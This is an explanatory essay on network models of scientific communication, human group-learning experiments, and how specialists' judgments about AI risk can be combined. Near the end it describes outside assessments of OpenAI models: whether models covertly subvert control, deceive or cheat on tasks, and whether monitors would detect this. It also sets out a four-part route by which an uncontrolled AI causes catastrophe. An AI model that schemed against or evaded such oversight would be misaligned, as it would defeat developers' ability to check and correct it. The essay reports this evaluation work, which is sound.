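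Even when everyone stays within range, a few investigators move the community toward the truth slowly. If all *n* people listen to one another, one investigator closes only a fraction α/*n* of the remaining distance per round. With 100 people and a weight α of 0.1, halving the distance takes about 700 rounds with one investigator and about 70 with ten.

An investigator can also move away from the truth late in the process. Suppose the truth and ε are both 0.2, and an investigator with a weight of 0.5 starts at 0.4. A colleague who does not investigate holds an opinion of 0.01. For five rounds the investigator hears nobody else and gets to 0.206. Her colleague is now within ε of her, so the next average pulls her down to 0.154. Both of them eventually reach the truth, but Kurz and Rambau show that this kind of interruption can come arbitrarily late, so ε, the weights and the size of the group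 are not enough to calculate a deadline.

Hegselmann, one of the model's inventors, reports in *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (2023) that he and Krause had overlooked how erratic it is. In the version without investigators, a community that reaches consensus at one value of ε can split at a larger one, when people listen to a wider range of opinions. The results are also so sensitive to rounding errors that he recommends calculating with exact fractions. Rounding could also change the result of the example above, because Jon and Kim start exactly 0.2 apart. If a computer stored this gap as slightly more than 0.2, Kim would stay at 0.2 forever.

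### Distrust between people who disagree

In Hegselmann and Krause's model, a lasting split requires some people who gather no evidence, but scientists can also divide when both sides gather it. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) give the example of chronic Lyme disease in *Scientific Polarization*. Some doctors believe that the infection often survives a short course of antibiotics and that long courses help. They cite studies in which macaques still tested positive after intensive treatment. Most doctors think the remaining symptoms come from earlier damage or other illnesses, and cite randomized trials in which long courses had no benefit. Both sides treat Lyme patients and read the same articles, but the majority regards the minority as quacks, and the minority suspects its critics of serving industry.

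O'Connor and Weatherall added this kind of distrust to Zollman's model, using only complete networks. An agent is unsure whether a colleague's result is genuine, and her doubt grows with *d*, the difference between their credences in B, the better option. If she would have given the evidence E a probability of P_i(E) beforehand, the probability she gives it after hearing the report is

P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, d·m) × (1 − P_i(E)).

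The multiplier *m* sets how quickly trust falls. She then updates by Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes's rule for uncertain evidence. It averages the credence she would have if E were true and the credence she would have if E were false, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. With a little algebra, the whole procedure reduces to

new credence = (1 − d·m) × (credence if she fully trusted the report) + d·m × (old credence),

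as long as *d·m* is below 1. If it is 1 or more, she ignores the report completely.

Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time, though for all the agents know it might be 40%, and *m* is 2. An agent with a credence of 0.6 tries B ten times and succeeds seven times, which raises her credence to 0.88. A colleague at 0.3 would rise to 0.68 if she fully trusted this result, but she discounts it because their credences differ, and rises only to 0.45. The gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so she will trust the next result less. A colleague who started at 0.25 would reach only 0.36, more than 0.5 below the first agent, and would ignore the first agent's later results unless the first agent lost confidence in B.

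O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 agents, with success rates for B from 0.501 to 0.8 and values of *m* from 0 to 3, and ran each setting 1,000 times. Overall, 40% of runs ended with everyone favoring B, 10% with everyone favoring A, and 50% with a permanent split. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because the percentages depend on the settings chosen. They count a run as split even if only one agent disagrees with the rest. The effect of *m* is more informative. When *m* is 1 or less, nobody ignores a colleague completely, so the community always agrees in the end, although at *m* = 1 this took two to three times as long as with full trust. Above 1, permanent splits become possible. As *m* rises further, splits become more common and more agents end up wrong.

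Distrust does so much damage here because agents who favor A don't test B, so they depend on others for all their evidence about it, and they least trust the people who could supply it. In another version, agents who disagree strongly enough with a colleague treat that colleague's evidence for B as a reason to doubt B. This made splits slightly more common and usually left more agents with false beliefs.

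The model does not show that real scientists should trust everyone equally, because all its agents are honest and equally competent, so any distrust among them is a mistake. O'Connor and Weatherall agree that it is sensible to ignore a known quack or a research committee run by the tobacco industry. They object to using agreement as the test of reliability. For disputes like the one over Lyme disease, they suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence, since each side might trust people whose views are closer to its own than the other side's are.

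Disagreement about one question can lead agents to ignore each other's evidence about another. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) gave agents two unrelated questions, plotted each agent's two credences as a point on a plane, and measured the straight-line distance between agents. Suppose two agents are certain of opposite answers to an old question but have the same credence about a new one. They are still a distance of 1 apart, so if *m* is 1 or more, they ignore each other's evidence about the new question too. In simulations where half the agents began on each side of the old question, opinions on the new one tended to divide along the same lines.

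Mild distrust was the one exception to this harm. When *m* was about 0.7, low enough that everyone still influenced everyone, slightly more agents reached the truth than with full trust. Weatherall and O'Connor think the distrust slowed learning just enough to stop the community from settling too early, as fewer links do in Zollman's simulations.

### Gas observers and mass observers

Scientists can share more than conclusions and evidence. A chemist in the 1770s could have told a colleague how much weight a metal should lose in burning if the phlogiston theory was right, and how strongly her experiments favored phlogiston over oxygen. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates agents who exchange one or both of these two kinds of message.

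Each agent has a separate set of estimates for each theory, and a degree of support for each theory relative to its rival. The estimates cover how far something burns, how much gas it takes up, and how its mass changes. In the model's units, both theories begin by predicting 1 for burning and gas uptake. The phlogiston theory predicts a mass change of −1, and the oxygen theory predicts +1. The true values are all 1, so the oxygen theory is right. Eight agents observe only gas uptake and eight observe only mass change, with some random error.

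In every round, agents exchange messages. Each agent then shifts her support toward the theory that had made her new observation more probable, and revises her estimates under both theories. A theory therefore loses support for a bad prediction even if the agent then adjusts it. For example, a mass observer who sees a metal gain weight will favor the oxygen theory more, and will also revise what she would expect if the phlogiston theory were true. If she passes on only this revised estimate, a gas observer learns what the phlogiston theory now predicts, but not that the prediction had to be corrected.

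Hallgren and colleagues ran each version 50 times, with the same observations in each. When agents shared only their estimates, and gave the other group's estimates 5% of the weight, the gas observers came to favor phlogiston and the mass observers favored oxygen. When they also shared their support for each theory, both groups favored oxygen. The mass observers' support barely changed, so the messages influenced almost only the group with the weaker evidence.

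The gas observers probably favored phlogiston because of a detail of the setup. Both theories predict the same average gas uptake, but in the oxygen theory, burning affects gas uptake through an additional uncertain quantity, so its predictions are slightly more spread out, with a variance of 0.86 instead of 0.82. Typical readings are therefore slightly more probable under the phlogiston theory, and this small advantage builds up round after round.

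The two groups' evidence differs greatly in strength. If the random error is as large as in the paper's other experiments, a first gas reading of 1 favors phlogiston by a factor of about 1.01, while a first mass reading of 1 favors oxygen by a factor of about 2.9. An agent who hears only which theory each group prefers would know that eight chemists favor each theory, but not how strong their evidence is.

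Support spread to the gas observers even though in each round they moved only 0.1% of the way, on a logarithmic scale, toward the mass observers' level of support. That level kept rising as evidence came in, and eventually it outweighed the gas observers' slight preference.

In another experiment, 24 agents saw readings that fitted the phlogiston theory for 80 rounds. The true mass change then switched from −1 to +1. Four agents still saw everything clearly after the switch, while the other 20 got only very weak evidence about gas and mass. The 20 became almost certain of the oxygen theory when agents shared their support, but did not reach that certainty within the 600 rounds when agents kept it private.

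Sharing estimates alone made the 20 agents switch even more slowly than sharing nothing, although it modestly improved their predictions. Estimates from the well-informed agents presumably improved the phlogiston theory's predictions before the 20 could see them fail, so the theory lost less support. When agents shared both estimates and support, the 20 switched soonest and predicted better than when agents shared support alone.

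These are small demonstrations, and Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The agents are given both theories at the start and never drop either, invent a third, or choose what to observe. They also agree on what every term means, which rival schools often don't. The experiments therefore don't show that a community discovers more if its members keep several theories in mind. Sharing support helped because the strongest evidence favored the right theory. If the mass observers' scales had all been faulty in the same way, the same messages would have spread their error to the gas observers.

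### What a specialist has to report

Specialists who tell each other only whether they believe a hypothesis may do worse than specialists who don't communicate. In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad simulated groups of ten agents who investigated a true hypothesis for 100 rounds. Under identical conditions, some groups shared their experimental results, some averaged their beliefs, some told their neighbors only whether they believed the hypothesis, and some did not communicate. When everyone interpreted evidence correctly, sharing results worked best and averaging came next. Groups that exchanged yes-or-no reports generally did worse than those that did not communicate, and individual runs often ended with nearly everyone right or nearly everyone wrong.

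Yes-or-no reports lead agents to count the same evidence repeatedly. If an agent's first experiment happens to go against the hypothesis, she says no, and each neighbor treats this as a new negative result. Unless something changes her mind, she says no again in the next round, and they count it again. Real listeners would probably notice the repetition, and Assaad concludes only that such models usually represent testimony too crudely. None of the methods was best in every situation.

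Sharing results works only if the listener can interpret them, and people consult specialists because they usually can't interpret the results themselves. A specialist can still report how strong her evidence is. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, measure this strength by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

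Suppose someone who considers the phlogiston and oxygen theories equally likely consults three chemists. Two have evidence that favors phlogiston by a factor of 1.2, and the third has evidence that favors oxygen by a factor of 10. Phlogiston would win a vote two to one. If each chemist also started from even odds, averaging their credences would give oxygen a probability of 0.61. If their evidence is independent, the listener can instead multiply the ratios, which gives odds of 10 to 1.44 in favor of oxygen, or a probability of 0.87.

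A credence alone would not be enough for this calculation. One chemist may be 90% sure of a theory because she began undecided and found evidence that favors it by a factor of 9. Another may have started out 90% sure and learned nothing since. Only the first chemist's credence should lead a listener to change their own. This problem does not arise in Hallgren's model because all the agents start out undecided between the theories.

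The listener also has to know where the evidence came from. If the two phlogiston chemists both rely on the same experiment, that experiment should count only once. A specialist can also be wrong about how strong her evidence is. Palmer's search for stomach bacteria looked like strong evidence to anyone who did not know about the stain.

Reporting evidence in full does not help if the listener distrusts the person reporting it. O'Connor and Weatherall's agents already report all their evidence and still divide into camps. Instead of judging colleagues by their conclusions, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest learning to distrust sources whose evidence persistently differs from most others'. That could work well when everyone tests the same thing, but a specialist's evidence may differ because nobody else is in a position to see it. If one chemist in a community measured mass and all the others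 measured gas, this rule could lead the others to distrust the only person with strong evidence.

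## Experiments on communication in human groups

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups solving problems on NK landscapes, and their results gave psychologists a prediction to test on people. Each agent copied the best solution among her contacts if it beat her own. Otherwise she changed one part of her solution and kept the change if it helped. A network is called efficient if information takes few steps, on average, to get from one member to another. Efficient networks did best on simple problems. On rugged landscapes they did better at first because good solutions spread quickly, but inefficient networks found better solutions in the end because their members had kept trying different things.

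Links do harm here even though every score is accurate, as in Grim's simulations. The Zollman effect depends on misleading results, so experiments on this prediction do not test it.

### Guessing numbers and drilling for oil

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked groups of 7 to 18 students to guess numbers between 0 and 100 over 15 rounds. A hidden curve determined how many points each number earned, and students could see the guesses and scores of their neighbors in a network. When the curve had a single peak, fully connected groups did better than groups in a small-world network, where most links are local and a few reach across the group. With several peaks, the small-world groups did better.

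Suppose the number 20 is worth 60 points, 80 is worth 100, and most other numbers are worth little. If one student tries 21 early, everyone in a fully connected group sees her score and starts guessing near 20. In a small-world group, students several links away have not seen her score yet, and one of them may come across 80. In one of the experiments, group members tended to converge on one solution and abandon the alternative even when the two were equally good.

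Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, got the opposite result on a rugged problem. They ran 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16, in which people spent 15 rounds choosing where to drill for oil on a two-dimensional map. In every network, each player saw the choices and scores of three others, but some networks were arranged so that information crossed the group in fewer steps. These more efficient networks did better, even though the map had the features that theorists expected to favor inefficient ones. Groups that shared information also did better on average than people who searched independently. Mason and Watts attribute their result to how individuals chose between exploring and copying, which depended on the network, on strategic considerations and on how much the map's peaks differed in value.

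### Combining two lines of work

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, studied problems whose best solutions combine separate discoveries, as a wheelbarrow combines a wheel with a lever. Groups of six tried to make a remedy against a virtual virus. Each person had 72 trials and in each one mixed three ingredients chosen from six, with repeats allowed. Of the 56 possible mixtures, two unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Mixtures containing A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and mixtures containing B1 could lead to B2 and B3. To get further, a group needed both A3 and B3.

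In the fully connected groups, everyone saw the other five members' remedies after every trial. Each partially connected group was split into three pairs, and people saw only their partner's remedies until trial 36. After that, members occasionally visited other pairs. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports that 144 students took part, which makes 12 groups of each kind.

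| Ingredients discovered | Fully connected groups | Partially connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

If the connections had made no difference, the chance that all seven successes would fall among the partially connected groups would have been about 0.2%. All seven groups also later combined A3 and B3.

Five of the partially connected groups failed. In three of them, all three pairs had followed the same path, so they had nothing to combine when they met. That is about as many as one would expect if each pair had picked its path by tossing a coin, since three coins match a quarter of the time. In the other two groups, the pairs started on different paths, but the visits came too early. The pairs that were behind saw that another pair's remedy was better and switched to it before their own path had produced anything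 useful.

Derex and Boyd designed the task to require two paths, so groups that followed only one predictably got stuck. The experiment's main contribution is to show that people copy each other enough for a group to end up on a single path. Participants adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery in almost 70% of cases. Fully connected groups reached their best remedy after 35 trials on average and made no improvement in the remaining 37. Going back to explore the other path would have meant accepting lower scores for a while, and participants could always copy a successful colleague instead.

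Isolation was also less harmful in the game than it is outside the laboratory, because players could easily learn new ingredients and could not forget how to make them. Derex and Boyd point out that small, isolated groups in the real world lose skills more often and innovate more slowly, so they expect an intermediate level of connection to be best.

### A data science competition

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, used a task closer to research. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics to build predictive models, for instance of a large company's weekly sales. For the sales problem, participants chose which of 14 variables to include, so there were 2¹⁴ (16,384) possible models. The variables were correlated and interacted, which made the landscape rugged. Ten people with 15 rounds each can try at most 150 models, less than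 1% of the total.

In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem from identical starting points, with a different problem for each trial. Seven trials used groups of 10, and one used groups of 20. One group was fully connected, and the other formed a ring in which each person saw the solutions of two neighbors on either side. To keep the amount of information equal, participants in the fully connected group saw only their group's top four solutions. In each round, a participant could add or remove one variable, or copy a better model that she could see.

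The ring group beat the fully connected group in all eight trials, both on the best model found and on the average quality of members' models. If the networks were equally good, the chance that the same one would win all eight is 2/2⁸, or 0.8%. The ring group's best model was on average 20% better than the fully connected group's, on a scale from the groups' starting performance to the best possible model. Four of the ring groups and none of the fully connected groups found the best possible model.

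After one round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the rings, because 64% of their members had copied the best one available. But people with the same model have the same next steps to choose from. Six people who share one model of 14 variables have only 14 single changes to try between them, compared with up to 84 if their models differ. By the last round, 84% of the people in the rings had a better model than the best one in the matching fully connected group.

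People in the two networks chose to explore equally often. Groups in the ring network tried 36% more distinct models because their members were exploring from different places. This is good evidence for the mechanism in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, and it rules out the simpler explanation that well-connected people lose the motivation to search.

However, the experiment made people behave much like the simulated agents. If a change made a participant's model worse, the software told her so and restored the old one. She could not accept a temporary loss to reach something better, or start again with a very different model. Brackbill and Centola chose this design to represent settings where people are under pressure to improve at every step. They also ran simulations in which agents sometimes moved to worse solutions at random, and the ring still did better. But people who are free to explore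 may search in more useful ways than moving at random.

### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Group size | Networks compared | Length | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and colleagues, number guessing | 7 to 18 | Fully connected, small-world and others | 15 rounds | Fully connected with one peak, small-world with several |
| Mason and Watts, drilling for oil | 16 | Faster and slower arrangements of three links per person | 15 rounds | Faster |
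| Derex and Boyd, virtual remedies | 6 | Fully connected, or three pairs with occasional visits | 72 trials | Pairs with visits |
| Brackbill and Centola, statistical models | 10 or 20 | Fully connected, or a ring with four links per person | 15 rounds | Ring |

Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict between their results and those of Mason and Watts to the task. On the oil map, a player could go from any point to any other in one move, so a group stuck on a low peak needed only one lucky guess to escape. A group that had spent 35 trials refining an A remedy could not jump to B3 without first discovering B1 and B2. A data scientist whose model differed from the best one in seven variables needed at least seven rounds to reach it, unless she could copy it. Mason, Jones and Goldstone provide strong evidence that the task matters, since they reversed the ranking of two networks just by changing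 the hidden curve.

People's willingness to explore probably also matters. Mason and Watts let players search wherever they liked, and people in the efficient networks kept trying different places even though they heard quickly about good ones. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, by Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, describes a follow-up on a similar task in which players watched what their neighbors did and avoided searching the same places. Extra links help such players by showing them which places others have already tried. Simulated agents that always copy the best solution they can see never use the information that way.

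The length of play explains less. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups were ahead for the first half of the experiment, so stopping at trial 36 would have led to the opposite conclusion. But the oil game and the data science competition both lasted 15 rounds, and the ring had overtaken the other network well before the end. Length could matter in comparing those two only because a person could explore much more in a round of the oil game, moving freely across a map, than in a round of the competition, changing one variable.

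The experiments also compared very different ranges of networks. In a group of 16 where everyone has three links, a player has three others at one step, at most six at two steps, and the remaining six at three or more, so the average distance is at least (3 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 6 × 3)/15 = 2.2 steps. In Brackbill and Centola's rings of ten, it was (4 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 3)/9, or about 1.7. By this measure, even the fastest network in the oil game was slower than the slow one in most of the data science trials. Smaldino and colleagues describe Mason and Watts's winning groups as fully connected, but they were not. Both results could be true if groups do best at some intermediate speed, as they did in Jonard and colleagues' simulations of larger communities.

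How people copy may also be part of the answer. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated groups with two copying rules. Inefficient networks did better when agents copied the most successful person they could see, while efficient networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. If an agent who follows the majority sees three contacts with three different solutions, she has no majority to follow and keeps searching by herself. A new solution therefore spreads only after several people have found it, which keeps the group varied even when it has many links. These agents use popularity only as a sign of quality, so their copying differs from the pressure to fit in that stops scientists from testing a theory they believe.

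### Diversity as the common factor

Smaldino and colleagues extend Zollman's claim about transient diversity to group problem solving in general. They think most of these results, and the simulations behind them, reflect the principle that anything that prolongs such diversity should improve the solution a group finally adopts. They add varied starting points, infrequent contact and errors in copying to the remedies that Zollman and others had studied. All of these work by widening the search or slowing the spread of solutions.

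They compare this to the study of altruism, where biologists proposed kinship, reciprocity and several other mechanisms before recognizing that each works by making cooperators more likely to meet one another. The comparison explains why a group that already has one source of variety may gain nothing from a second. Several studies suggest that such groups do better with efficient networks. On this account, Mason and Watts's players supplied the variety themselves, so slower communication only held them back.

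This explains the oil game, but it also shows that the principle is hard to refute. Someone defending it can attribute a sparse network's success to the diversity the network preserved, and can still explain a dense network's success by saying its members preserved diversity some other way. To test the principle, experimenters have to measure diversity separately from success. Brackbill and Centola did this by counting distinct models, but the network affected both diversity and how fast solutions spread. A more direct test would give some groups more diverse starting models and keep the network the same for all groups.

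Smaldino and colleagues allow for exceptions when a problem is simple enough to solve by trial and error, or when members want different things. Fewer links can also help for reasons unrelated to diversity. In an early experiment they describe, each member of a five-person group held a card with several symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on every card. Groups with the fewest open channels did best. The task had no rival approaches to preserve, so these groups probably did better because they were easier to organize.

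A network can also affect the search for facts differently from the search for explanations. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, varied the structure of 16-person networks while people worked on a complex problem. In a clustered network, a person's contacts are also in contact with one another. Clustering led people to find more varied information but propose less varied theories. A tightly knit research group may therefore gather evidence well while its members all interpret it in the same way, and counting the facts it has found would not reveal the problem.

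People also use their contacts for more than copying. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, built a model in which agents can also work together and find solutions neither would have found alone. Inefficient networks did better when agents mostly copied, and highly connected networks did better when they mostly collaborated. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same number of individuals working independently. In Mason and Watts's experiment, people who shared information outperformed people who searched alone, which suggests they were doing more than the simplest simulated copiers. But participants in most of the experiments saw only solutions and scores. They could not discuss why a solution worked, which is a large part of what scientists use communication for.

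Historical records can follow larger communities for longer than experiments can. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* traces how professional and amateur players have opened their games. After the Second World War, openings were most varied when players belonged to many small communities, and variety declined as players gathered into fewer, larger ones. This fits the idea that connection reduces diversity. It is weaker evidence that the lost diversity was useful, because players may have dropped some openings after learning that they were bad. The decline may also have other causes, since players were not randomly assigned to communities and, in the last period, everyone could learn the same moves from programs stronger than any human.

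### What the laboratory leaves out

Participants in these experiments shared their results automatically. Real groups have to decide what to mention, and they often fail to bring up what only one member knows. Smaldino and colleagues describe a study in which university students met to choose the best applicant from a pool. Giving members different information did not change whom they chose, because they mostly discussed what the others already knew.

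Suppose three committee members all know the same two good points about one candidate, and each also knows one good point about a second candidate that the others don't know. Together they know three good points about the second candidate and only two about the first, but if they discuss only what they all know, they will choose the first. Changing who talks to whom would not help this committee, since all its members can already talk to each other. The models of specialists who see different evidence exclude this failure by assumption when they have every agent report what she has observed.

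The largest group in the network experiments had 20 members, and the games ended within a single session. Brackbill and Centola paid participants at most $10. No participant had spent a career on a model, trained students in it, or needed a grant to try another. In science, such commitments and funding needs could make rival theories last longer than they did in the laboratory, or they could make a field settle on one sooner if all the funding goes to the current favorite. The experiments provide no evidence about which happens more often.

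Participants also learned how good a solution was as soon as they tried it, and could see at once whether a colleague's was better. Scientists may wait years for a decisive test and then disagree about what it showed. Slower and less certain feedback might make people copy less, because they would have less reason to trust an apparent success, or copy more, because popularity would be one of the few signs of quality.

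Testing the Zollman effect on people would take a different kind of experiment, with options whose results can mislead, and a very large number of participants. Even if people behaved exactly like Zollman's agents, the cycle's advantage over the complete network would be only about 8 percentage points for groups of ten. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 160 groups for each network, or more than 3,000 people in total.

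## Splitting judgment about AI risk among specialists

Kitcher's model concerns the best way to divide researchers among different approaches to a problem. In AI safety, it can inform how many researchers should study the internal workings of AI models, how many should build systems to monitor them, and how many should try something that almost nobody else is trying. It does not help decide whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe to accept.

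Researchers may choose an approach they consider less promising because the better one is crowded, so their choice of work reveals little about their beliefs. The number of people who study a danger also does not show how probable it is, because that number depends on funding and because people who already take the danger seriously are more likely to make a career of studying it.

Anyone who wants a probability therefore needs another way to use what specialists know, and one way is to break up the question. Take the claim that by 2035 an AI system outside its developers' control will cause a catastrophe. One route to that outcome has four parts:

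| Part | What has to happen | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI systems become able to cause a catastrophe by 2035 | People who measure and forecast AI progress |
| Aims | Training gives such a system aims its developers did not want | Researchers who study how training shapes models |
| Safeguards | Tests, monitoring and access controls fail to stop it | Security engineers and outside evaluators |
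| Response | Companies and governments fail to contain it in time | People who study regulation and emergencies |

Hardly anyone is an expert on all four. Separating the parts also helps people find where they disagree. Two people may both give the claim a 6% probability, one because she doubts that such capable systems will exist by 2035, the other because he expects them soon but trusts the safeguards. They would want to fund very different research.

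### Why nobody can just multiply the parts

Suppose two specialists each give their own part a probability of 0.5. The chance that both parts happen is 0.25 if they are independent, 0.5 if either both happen or neither does, and 0 if each rules out the other. With four parts at 0.5 each, the chance that all of them happen is about 0.06 if they are independent and 0.5 if either all happen or none do, an eightfold difference with the same individual estimates.

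A common cause can link the parts. Suppose there is an even chance that capabilities grow fast enough for the claim to come true. If they do, developers have less time to test their systems, and each of the other three parts has a probability of 0.7. If growth is slow, each has a probability of 0.3. Every specialist who considers only her own part will correctly answer 0.5, and multiplying the four answers gives 0.06. But the claim requires fast growth, so the right figure is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.17. (This assumes that the last three parts are independent once the speed of growth is known.)

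The links can also work in the other direction, since fast progress might frighten governments into acting. If their response fails with a probability of only 0.3 when growth is fast, the figure drops to 0.07. Deciding which direction is more realistic requires someone who knows about both AI progress and governments.

The standard remedy is to ask each specialist a conditional question. The security engineer estimates how likely safeguards are to fail if systems are this capable and have these unwanted aims, rather than how likely they are to fail in general. Multiplying the answers is then correct, but she has to reason about a situation that other fields have described to her, and she may misunderstand what they mean by "capable". Her answer is also hard to check because nobody can score it unless the situation arises.

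AI may not be much help with this yet. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, although these systems already equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

The number of parts also affects the result. If cautious specialists tend to answer 0.8 whatever the question, multiplying their answers gives 0.41 for four parts and 0.17 for eight, so someone could make a risk look small by dividing it into many parts. A single chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. The table leaves out the possibility that people use a perfectly obedient AI system to cause one.

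Specialists' judgments about different parts of the question may be correlated even when the parts are independent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on tests such as FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. These views need not go together, since someone could expect test scores to rise rapidly and still think the tests miss most of what matters. If one general view of AI shapes a person's answers on every part, a mistake in that view will affect all of them, and splitting the question among people who share the view will not remove it.

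### Specialists and generalists as forecasters

Much of the evidence on how specialists judge AI risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares them with superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave it 3%.

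To find the source of the disagreement, the institute then brought together 22 people who were either worried or skeptical about AI risk for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried participants, all of them specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. After long discussion, neither side had moved much toward the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

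The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants 40%, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction or a major decline in population. So part of their disagreement may be about how soon dangerous systems will arrive, a question that belongs in the first row of the table. But the thousand-year question covered a broader set of outcomes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

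The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts had performed about equally well overall on the tournament's 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. This does little to settle who is right about 2100. Even humanity's survival through the century would favor an extinction forecast of 0.38% over one of 3% by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03.

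Equal performance across several subjects could also hide a difference on AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AI specialists gave 9%, though only five of them answered. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less, while company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. This is some reason to trust specialists more on the speed of progress, but the comparison covers a single period when AI advanced unusually fast. If progress had been slow, superforecasters' lower forecasts might have been the most accurate.

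Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), experts and superforecasters differed little in the first three months of surveys, and where they differed, the experts expected more progress. The experts' forecasts did not differ systematically by field, so giving the economic questions to economists and the technical ones to computer scientists might not have changed the answers much. The lack of difference between fields could mean that specialists have already absorbed one another's knowledge, or that specialist knowledge adds little on questions this broad.

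When somebody else interprets the answers to a survey question, they can misread them even if the question is simple. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* noticed that one question had asked panelists to predict other people's judgments, but the write-up treated the answers as ordinary forecasts, an error the institute then corrected. The difference matters because someone who is 70% sure that progress will be fast may also expect nearly everyone to call it fast if it is.

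Another problem with surveys of AI researchers is that nobody knows why the answers change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. Researchers may have responded to real progress, or they may have followed an old habit of placing AGI about 15 to 25 years away. The newer date, 24 years away, fits that habit, but the older one was more than 40 years away. Asking the same people repeatedly should help distinguish these explanations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eighth survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists returned to a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040.

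### Four assessors inside OpenAI

AI companies have begun to divide the examination of their systems among outside specialists. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organizations whose staff will work with the company's internal systems. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes what each has agreed to do.

| Assessor | Agreed task | Part of the risk claim |
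|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Aims and safeguards |
| Goodfire | Analyze what happens inside models, to monitor and debug training | Aims |
| METR | Look for unwanted behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and later test its monitors | Aims and safeguards |
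| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Aims |

None of these tasks covers how fast capabilities are growing, or what OpenAI and governments would do after a bad finding. OpenAI describes the first phase as a study of alignment and safeguards, so it left the other parts out deliberately. But four favorable reports would still leave two rows of the first table unexamined.

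Apollo's task is a small version of the problem of links. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will send six people for four months to examine four areas: whether training encourages models to subvert control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have done so during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable.

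The answer to the third question depends on the answer to the fourth. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% credence that models have attempted subversion, then finds no sign of it. If she would have noticed an attempt 90% of the time, her credence should fall to about 2%. If she would have noticed only 30% of the time, it should fall only to about 15%. Apollo will study both questions, so it can make this calculation. If one organization searched for attempts and another tested the chance of detecting them, someone would have to combine their results.

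The assessors also see only what their agreements allow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in detail:

- Its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.
- OpenAI reviews the choice of staff, and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.
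- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.
- Transluce accepts no payment, and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive its unredacted findings.

Transluce adds that this access is not comparable to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

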